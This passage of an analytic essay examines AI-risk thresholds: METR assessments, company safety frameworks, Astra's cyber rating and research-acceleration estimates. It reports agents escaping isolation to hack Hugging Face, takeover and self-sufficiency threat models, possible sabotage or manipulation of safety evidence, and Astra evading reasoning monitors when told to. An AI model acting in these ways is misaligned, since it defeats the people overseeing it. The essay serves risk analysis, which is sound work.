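The verdict assumes a company that investigates and tries hard to regain control. Agents could more easily outlast a company that failed to notice, or didn't want to interrupt its own research, so the same agents could be above the threshold at one company and below it at another. METR also expected rogue deployments to become more robust within months "absent stronger alignment, security, and monitoring", as quoted in Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026).

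METR had more independence in this exercise than in its earlier work with companies. The participating companies had no right to approve the public report, though they could redact private information or quietly leave the exercise. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and did not think very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions.

A few months later, in July, OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that over several months more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped environments meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They found a way to communicate, took on different roles, and passed information to later agents. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and helped to investigate, compared the hack with the rogue-agent incidents of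 six months earlier and wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is her impression, and there is no scale to check it against. But the incident shows that agents can work together on a large scale without permission even when their judgement is well below that of top experts.

Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, gave three public lectures on AI takeover in November 2026. According to Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the hack followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would, except mainly that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. The agents therefore lacked certain motives, whereas METR's spring assessment had found that they lacked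 abilities. The hack doesn't show which matters more, because the agents were not trying to take control and so never tested whether they could keep it. Cotra and Christiano are married, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so their warnings are not independent readings of the evidence.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat its four-company exercise in late 2026. Between 12 August and 29 October, it carried out a different assessment of Anthropic alone, measuring how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises the results, which METR published on 5 November. Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3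 times. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of this acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause it.

The assessment found no major bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but METR was not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times. Mowshowitz explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. OpenAI published richer data on its own models the same month. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI found only a small increase in those models' rate of progress on a similar measure.

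Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. A doubling in the pace of progress also differs from METR's own warning sign, which is a more than tenfold speed-up for researchers.

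This doesn't change the spring grades for rogue deployments, but it may affect how long they stay valid. If models improve twice as fast, a safety margin that would have lasted a year will last only six months. But METR measured the doubling on well-specified tasks. The abilities it had found missing in the spring, such as stealth and strategic judgement, are much harder to specify and may not be improving at the same rate.

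### Lists of dangerous capabilities

Before METR could examine agents inside the companies, most attempts to place the upper threshold were lists of capabilities that would call for strong precautions. The companies' own lists came with little explanation of how they had chosen the items. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, tried to supply the missing reasoning. A tripwire is a capability that a developer should not let a model reach without strong precautions in place, even if that means delaying the model. He proposed six, all of them provisional:

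- advising a non-expert on making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon;
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind;
- making professional persuasion much more effective for its cost;
- greatly strengthening a moderately resourced state's cyber operations;
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new software flaws;
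- automating or dramatically speeding up AI research and development.

To identify dangerous capabilities, Karnofsky imagined an AI with the intellectual abilities of some type of human expert, then considered what could go wrong if many people could use it and run many copies. He pictured it as a remote worker that could write code and use the internet but could not spy in person. A capability qualified only if it might emerge fairly soon and if quick, cheap measures would not remove the danger. It also had to carry a substantial chance of more than $10 billion in damage, or a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion.

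He also took into account how people would respond. An AI that is very good at fraud, for example, might not qualify, because the first incidents could lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before losses grew too large. The tripwires are therefore meant to be capabilities that stay dangerous after society has adapted.

Karnofsky wanted a "limit eval" for each tripwire, meaning the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For the first tripwire, the AI might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making such a weapon. A model that passed might still be unable to do the harm in the real world, but developers would have no harder test to show that, so they should assume a strong possibility that it could do the harm.

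Five of the six tripwires mainly concern what people could do with AI. The sixth is the most relevant to AI acting on its own, and Karnofsky used it partly as an early warning of AI that could do independent research in other fields.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, divided this sixth tripwire into two thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 participants. An AI company reaches the first when giving up AI agents in its software research would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This threshold is easier to reach than Cotra's parity, which is based on losing all of them. Clymer and colleagues say that by this stage, agents with bad goals might sabotage safety research or use the company's computers for dangerous work of their own.

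AI agents cross the second threshold when they could, within about a year, improve themselves or other systems until the result could disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They must be able to do this with less than a hundred times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with no more human help than a handful of people with general technical skills could give. An AI could therefore cross this threshold while still unable to cause a catastrophe itself. Clymer and colleagues think the second threshold may be higher than the first, and that AI may never cross it if software cannot be improved quickly with limited computing power.

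They do not expect much resistance from governments by default, because government institutes at the time tested models only before release and could not track what companies were using internally. Most of the safety practices they recommend would take more than two years to prepare.

The UK's AI Security Institute has turned similar ideas into tests. For autonomous AI, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers simplified tasks in AI research and development and in self-replication (an AI copying itself onto other computers), as well as basic skills that an AI would need before it could do anything hazardous. Passing a simplified self-replication test does not show that a model could keep running in the real world while people hunted for it.

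Nobody has settled at what point automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Fist, Khan and colleagues (*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, 2026) write that someone will have to specify this threshold first if slowing AI down becomes necessary. They would want the government to give any company that crossed it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

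### Doing without people

The most extreme threshold for catastrophe is the point at which AI no longer depends on humans. In 2026, Cotra's newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, published a scheme that grades automation by what would happen to a sector of the economy if all its human workers disappeared. The scheme appears to be Cotra's own, and Greenblatt credits her with its middle grade, parity.

| Grade | What happens to the sector's output without people |
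|---|---|
| Adequacy | It falls drastically, but not to zero |
| Parity | It falls, but by less than it would without the AI |
| Supremacy | It rises |

Chess programs have reached supremacy, because a person working with one now adds nothing to its play. Farm machines contribute enormously, but they have not even reached adequacy, because they would stop without people.

Cotra applies the grades to AI research and to AI production, which includes the chip factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She doubts that AI research had reached adequacy when she wrote. She thinks agents would probably get hopelessly stuck within weeks if they had to do all of it, though she would not be completely shocked if they didn't. She defines full automation of AI research as the point, somewhat beyond parity, where losing all the technical staff would slow progress by less than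 25 percent. This is a looser test than Greenblatt's.

The highest level in the scheme is supremacy in AI production, at which people would be worse than useless for achieving any goal that an outsider could verify in the physical world. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and Cotra thinks AI could trivially take over the world if it wanted to. She doesn't need to assume anything about how people would respond, because no response would be effective. But a catastrophe requires far less capability than this, so this level does little to locate the upper threshold.

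*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) describes a lower threshold. AI is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died, using the robots, factories and power stations already in place. This depends on where people have installed AI as well as on what it can do. Cotra argues that AI would have to become self-sufficient before it killed everyone, or it would destroy itself too.

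That makes self-sufficiency one of the few proposed *necessary* conditions for a catastrophe, so it could in principle be used to show that useful AI comes before catastrophic AI. But it applies only to extinction, and only if the AI cares about surviving and people are not using it to kill. Cotra herself thinks AI could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while still relying on people for important physical work.

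In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagreed about how much physical work that would be. Cotra suggested that a large AI population with millions of robots might need only thousands of people for the remaining jobs. These people could be unskilled, wearing head cameras and following the AI's instructions through earpieces. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across mines, forests and telephone poles all over the world. He also pointed out that much of the knowledge needed to run a chip factory is unwritten and held only by the people who work there.

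Lee thinks there is less than a 10 percent chance that AI will become fully self-sufficient within 20 years, but that it could run a society of obedient humans a decade or more before becoming self-sufficient. He hopes people wouldn't accept this. An AI that needs a thousand workers might be able to bribe or threaten them all, but one that needs tens of millions could face a strike.

### Does TEDAI mark the threshold?

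TEDAI, an AI that beats top experts at virtually all remote work, seems like a natural marker for the upper threshold because it would have the abilities METR found missing. A person can plan a campaign, hide it from investigators and predict their next move while working remotely, so a TEDAI would by definition do these things better than the best people.

However, an AI with serious weaknesses could still cause a catastrophe in a way that avoids them, perhaps through biology. The economics writer Noah Smith, in his introduction to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing viruses. He adds that it might hardly matter whether a suicidal individual, a doomsday cult or a rogue AI was behind it. This is Smith's opinion, and he does not estimate how capable the AI would have to be, but an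 AI that could design such viruses need not be good at anything else.

AI could also lead to catastrophe by speeding up AI research. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected that the company's argument left out the possibility of research speeding up substantially before AI had fully automated it. In that case the AI doing the research might be harmless, and the danger would come from successors that arrived before anyone was ready. Clymer and colleagues describe a similar scenario outside the company, in which escaped AI becomes extremely dangerous only after improving itself for months or years.

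An AI's weaknesses matter more when people are actively opposing it. The agents METR examined in the spring could do weeks of engineering work but could not have hidden a large operation from a company that was looking for it. An AI therefore seems to need capabilities closer to TEDAI to win a long contest with alert opponents than to carry out a sudden attack or escape unnoticed.

An AI that outperforms every human expert might still fail to take over. By Christiano's definition, AI has taken over when AI systems are in charge on Earth and anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. In an interview quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano describes AI that is much better than humans at almost everything, and says people would have "very little chance of competing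 with them or controlling them". That AI is more capable than TEDAI, which may be only slightly better than the experts it outperforms. He also imagines billions of agents thinking much faster than people, with advantages in hacking, politics, robotics and new weapons.

TEDAI's definition doesn't specify the number of copies. Greenblatt allows the AI's work to cost up to five times as much as a human expert's. At that price, a budget that employs 10,000 human experts would pay for AI work equal to that of only 2,000. A few thousand expert-level AIs in one building would be far easier to stop than billions running the economy, yet both groups would count as TEDAI.

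In Liron Shapira's *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, the cybersecurity expert Zack Korman says that humanity could "easily, trivially defeat a country of Einsteins in a data center". He expects AI to cause lesser damage before it could cause extinction, which would give people a chance to stop it, with a drone strike on the AI company if nothing else worked. Shapira, the host, replies that a billion minds running at ten times human speed could take over the world, and that he can't see anyone at the AI companies with a stop button.

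Korman's argument depends on the early failures being visible and on people acting on them in time. The Hugging Face hack partly supports him, since it became public and outside experts investigated it. But NPR reports that independent researchers have found further incidents that they say OpenAI knew about and did not disclose.

TEDAI is therefore a poor guide to where danger begins, because some routes to catastrophe need much less capability and others may need more. It is more useful for marking the point beyond which a developer can't assume its AI is too incompetent to do great harm, and must rely on the AI's motives or on safeguards that would hold even if the AI tried to defeat them.

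People who agree on the pace of AI progress might still disagree widely about the danger. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small survey in 2025 of eight AI experts and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. @IT's *AI開発が“壊滅的な結末”につながる可能性は？* (2025) reports that the median expert saw an 18.5 percent chance of AI causing a global crisis on the scale of Covid-19, compared with 0.3 percent for the median superforecaster. Both groups gave higher figures when they assumed that AI progress would become three or ten times as fast, but the gap between them did not close. The sample is too small for the exact medians to mean much, but such a large gap between groups assuming the same speed suggests that they disagree at least partly about how well the rest of the world would cope.

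## Where do AI companies' safety frameworks draw their lines?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have to decide when to tighten their precautions even though experts disagree about the danger. Their safety frameworks all include thresholds for AI research, so readers can compare these thresholds with Greenblatt's labour factor and the AI Futures Project's milestones.

### The lines for AI research

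Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for AI research, which its models can reach in either of two ways. Under version 3.4, effective since 8 July 2026, they reach it if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. They also reach it if Anthropic sees or expects a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities improve overall. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

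Reaching this threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to run ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the commitment as pursuing the relevant goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, but Anthropic says those goals are not hard commitments. Anthropic recommends a much higher standard for the industry as a whole, under which a developer at this level should make a strong argument that not even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, that its own chief executive couldn't either, and that the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic does not promise to meet that standard if its competitors don't.

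OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what it calls AI self-improvement, both measured against a 2024 baseline. A model reaches the lower one, High, if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have security controls that meet the framework's High standard.

OpenAI's upper line, Critical, is fully automated AI research. OpenAI would consider it reached if an AI agent were a superhuman research scientist, or if a new generation of model took a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, at a pace the company could sustain for several months. OpenAI's example is repeating the step from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. At the Critical line, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. On paper, this is much stricter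 than Anthropic's obligation.

These rules date from April 2025. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026 that it would revise them, but it apparently has not yet done so. In September it still judged its newest model by the 2025 thresholds, and the posts listed on its *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include no new version.

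Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The September 2025 version had two for AI research. A model reached the first if using it in AI development made progress substantially faster than in the past, and the second if it could do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. Neither level included a numerical speed-up or a baseline year. Google DeepMind (2025) reserves its most rigorous governance and safeguards for threats at these levels, though it applies some precautions earlier. Version 3.1, from April 2026, groups the AI research levels with the danger of misaligned AI and adds a level for stealth and situational awareness, which is a model's understanding of its own circumstances.

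### What a doubling of progress would take

Anthropic's doubling test applies to overall progress, so researchers working twice as fast would not be enough to meet it. In an example from a footnote in the policy, a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, so its effective compute grows ninefold. Progress has doubled when the company achieves two years' growth in one, or about 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still only triples that year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which would ordinarily take three years.

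Under Greenblatt's 2026 formula, labour must be multiplied by about 5.3 to double the pace of progress. Doubling the staff's speed would make overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast. The next table adds OpenAI's fivefold test and shows how both results change with software's share of progress and the exponent on labour. The last row splits progress evenly between software and computing power, as Anthropic's example does and as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed.

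| Software's share of progress | Exponent | Labour factor for doubled progress | Labour factor for fivefold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 0.55 | 5.3 | 34 |
| 2/3 | 0.3 | 21 | 660 |
| 2/3 | 0.7 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 0.55 | 7.4 | 54 |

Under Greenblatt's preferred settings, Anthropic's threshold of a doubling falls between his 3x AI and 10x AI. OpenAI's threshold of a fivefold speed-up falls well after the 10x AI, at about the labour factor he guesses for TEDAI. METR's warning sign, AI that makes researchers more than ten times as fast, falls between the two companies' thresholds. The fivefold column is much less reliable, because most of its values are beyond the range where Greenblatt trusts his formula.

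Anthropic's wording might also let a weaker AI reach the threshold, since automation only has to be a substantial cause of the doubling. If AI were responsible for half of the extra progress, and more chips and staff for the rest, AI alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5. That requires a labour factor of only about 2.8. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, but this is not enough to establish whether the company has reached its threshold, which is about overall capabilities.

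Passing a test based on jobs doesn't establish how much AI would speed up research. Suppose AI could replace every researcher but cost five times as much. The budget in Greenblatt's comparison equals the payroll, so it would buy only a fifth of the work the staff already do. The AI would pass Anthropic's replacement test but add little to the company's research. If it were also much faster or cheaper than people, it could add an enormous amount.

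OpenAI's High threshold probably implies a labour factor below 2. Giving every researcher an assistant is roughly like doubling the staff, which helps less than making the existing staff twice as fast. Google DeepMind's threshold of "substantially" faster progress could mean almost any number.

### Useful and dangerous at the same line

None of these lines is an estimate of where catastrophe begins. OpenAI treats its High line for self-improvement partly as a deadline for making significant progress on the safety research and security it will need at the Critical line. Even the Critical line marks only a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

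Companies also draw their lines partly according to what they can test. OpenAI sets a threshold for a capability only if it can measure it and other criteria are met. It has not yet set one for AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and resist being shut down, because it thinks its account of that threat is not mature enough. METR regards much the same ability, rogue replication, as one of two precursors to a takeover. Anthropic's research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development in principle, but for now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because AI research is easier to assess.

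The same level of research ability can make AI both useful and dangerous. AI that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers could probably do much of the work that Leike and Carlsmith want from an automated alignment researcher. Anthropic also warns that such AI could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. By then, AI might be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessments, and might be good enough at deception to manipulate the evidence. People would therefore have less reason to trust AI safety research, even though there would be plenty of it.

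Another of Anthropic's thresholds is even more relevant to the plan of having AI make its successors safe. It applies to AI that people rely on heavily, that has extensive access to sensitive assets, and that has a *moderate* ability to act on its own and deceive people. Anthropic is concerned that such AI could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. It expects the threshold to apply first to AI used inside AI companies, because that AI could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

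An automated alignment researcher would probably meet this description early, because its job would give it that access. The threshold depends on both what the AI can do and how people use it, so a company could cross it by giving an existing model a new job.

### Astra and Opus 5.5

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the first model it had placed there. A model reaches this level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

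Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and along the way found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it escaped from a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer itself, and combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of it. This is strong evidence of skill, but the definition says "many" systems and OpenAI's two main examples are one browser and one operating system, so the company had to judge how far the skill extends.

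At this level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face hack, and it held back larger runs for longer. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, restarted the large run on 28 August, and released Astra on 3 September, two days after the announcement. By then it had concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. The public version refuses many hacking requests, and OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

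The Critical label describes what Astra can do with the right tools and access. The danger of releasing it depends on the safeguards, and the evidence on those is mixed. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get round its rules on hacking, compared with 59 percent for Sol. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face hack, Sol tried to break into off-limits targets in 56 percent of tests and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded.

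Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September 2026, falls between two thresholds. It reaches the one for known chemical or biological weapons, meaning it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. At this threshold, Anthropic's policy calls for at least "ASL-3" protections, including automatic filters on dangerous requests, controls on who gets exemptions, and security measures.

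Opus 5.5 does not reach the threshold for novel weapons that could do at least as much harm as Covid-19. A model reaches it only if a team with millions of dollars and staff with recent doctorates could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. Missing this threshold doesn't show where Opus 5.5 falls in the wide range between helping a science graduate and replacing such a specialist.

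Companies could also classify the same model differently. OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology includes AI that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. AI that helped an expert do this but could not replace one might cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. The companies also use different baselines. For its lower threshold, OpenAI compares the AI's help with the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's novel-weapons test uses a hypothetical world with only the best AI of 2023.

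### Who decides, and what they have changed

Some of the thresholds are vague even to people who follow these documents closely. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that the High line for biology doesn't specify whether a model must help 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. It also objects that the High line for hacking requires automation, although AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. It is less critical of the self-improvement category, where it considers models below High no cause for alarm. It says the Critical line for hacking seems "extremely high", but Astra reached that line within 17 months of the framework's publication.

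*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a stronger case against the fivefold test, arguing that it would be triggered too late because about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before OpenAI had to act. That figure holds if "several months" means seven, since seven months at five times the normal pace produces just under three years of progress. OpenAI might notice a superhuman research agent earlier and stop then, but its framework doesn't define such an agent precisely. The critique also objects that OpenAI never defines a "generational" improvement and that no outside evaluator checked the self-improvement results for its GPT-5.5 model.

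The critique proposes instead that an independent body order a halt when a model's 50 percent time horizon passes two months. This rule is clearer, but nobody can currently apply it because two working months are about 334 hours, far longer than METR can reliably measure.

The companies themselves judge whether their models have crossed a line. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can accept or reject with oversight from a board committee. The Financial Times reported that in late July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed the most serious risks, and divided the work among other teams, according to *OpenAI расформировала свою команду по экстремальным рискам ИИ* (2026). *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers DeepMind's latest framework an improvement, but criticises it for relying on internal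 judgement with little outside accountability.

Companies can also change their rules. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 update allowed it to release a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one, though it had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". Experts were split over the changes, and some praised OpenAI for publishing the update. OpenAI said it rewrote the framework partly because more frequent releases require faster testing, and partly because of its experience with the first version. It now wants to change the framework again because of the Hugging Face hack and Astra's abilities. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* notes that much of the framework dates from 2023, and that models are now approaching or crossing its thresholds.

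Anthropic used to have a lower threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced its old system of thresholds with a rewritten policy. The current version has no entry-level threshold, though Anthropic acknowledges in it that earlier or more measurable research thresholds might be sensible.

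Anthropic says it rewrote the framework in response to competition. It argues that if one company paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. That is a reason to promise less when acting alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic needed to remove the entry-level threshold, since a company can keep a threshold as a warning without promising to pause there.

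Anthropic also clarified the doubling test. The February 2026 policy described AI that would "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", which readers pointed out could mean doubling either progress or researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified progress, and it says the edit did not significantly change the policy. By Greenblatt's formula, though, doubling progress requires more than twice the labour factor that doubling productivity does.

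## Have the conversions from capability to research speed-up held?

In *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, Greenblatt guessed that AI able to handle two-day tasks would help a company as much as having its staff work ten times faster, making overall AI progress about 3.2 times as fast. Companies seem to have since built such models. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR judged that the best internal models of February and March 2026 probably had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, which is two working days. Greenblatt allows a company about six months to adapt to a new AI, so a 3.2-fold speed-up should have been visible by the autumn. METR looked for a speed-up at Anthropic between August and October and found that the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

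A doubling is more than Greenblatt expected for 2026, but much less than his 2024 table implies for two-day tasks. Either he overestimated one of the conversions (from task length to labour, or from labour to progress), or METR's horizon is the wrong task length to use in his table.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic was less certain in the private version that METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was a speed-up factor just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two.

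When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, it found no sustained doubling in the rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. The document published with the model estimated the speed-up at 1.5x or more, according to Mowshowitz, and the one for Haiku 5.5 estimated it at 1.7x.

METR published two documents on the question on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research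 group says* also quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration".

The doubling comes from the other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

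Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

The case for a lasting acceleration also depends heavily on models that the public can't test. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. The unreleased models are hard to reconcile with that reading, and including them raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. According to Infobae, METR also warns that progress before October 2025 may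 have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary pace afterward look fast.

Anthropic's redactions make METR's guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration even harder to check. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives some of the reasoning that remains public, which is that a hiring spree, a lot of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it has lasted.

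METR's result and Anthropic's September finding conflict less than they seem to. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused four fifths of the increase, AI alone has made it only about 1.8 times as fast. But the threshold in Anthropic's policy requires only that automation is plausibly a substantial cause of a doubling. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks the company has already met that threshold. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish responded by promising the company's own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against the policy, according to ETV Bharat.

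### Personal speed and company speed

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR found for the company. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview multiplied their output by about 4, according to gentic.news. By October, staff using the most capable internal model put the figure at around 12, about double what they reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR considers these informal Slack polls very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain at their own work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

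METR has experimental reasons to distrust such estimates. In early 2025 it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. The slowdown is out of date, because the models were far weaker than those of 2026, but the misjudgement is still relevant because it shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI is helping them.

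METR's attempt to repeat the trial ran into trouble because developers had come to rely on AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), developers kept tasks out of the study if they expected AI to speed them up. The remaining tasks were probably ones where AI helped less, so the study would understate how useful AI was. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, so time per task no longer measured how much they got done. Because of these problems, the follow-up can't supply a reliable labour factor for Greenblatt's scale. METR began looking at alternatives, such as automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts.

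Another approach starts from the amount of code people produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) asked what this implies for a researcher's total output, given that coding is only part of the job. He used several standard economic models, and in all of them coding agents more than double that output. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion. It holds only if each new line of code is as good and as concise as the old ones, and Greenblatt thinks AI-written code is sloppier.

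Even on Kwa's assumptions, eight times as much code could yield far less than eight times as much research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code had become the constraint at Anthropic by mid-2026. The company called this a textbook case of Amdahl's law, under which the slower parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up one part.

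AI has also started to help with parts of research other than coding. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that people chose in research sessions with the ones its best model chose. The model's choice was better 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But choosing a next step is a much smaller task than the six-day projects that Kirgis and colleagues' agents mishandled, where the agents had to decide for themselves which ideas to drop.

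Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure the whole job. The company reported in September that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and if those ratings understate how much people steered the work or overstate what the AI contributed, the index will be too high.

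Even an accurate share would not be a speed-up. In Kwa's simplified forecasting model, where people do only the tasks that AI can't, a 26 percent share would multiply the staff's output by

1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

This overstates the gain by ignoring any time people spend supervising Claude, and understates it by ignoring Claude's help with the other 74 percent of the work. The index could therefore rise 26-fold or more in six months while the labour factor rises much less.

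### Whether faster research feeds on itself

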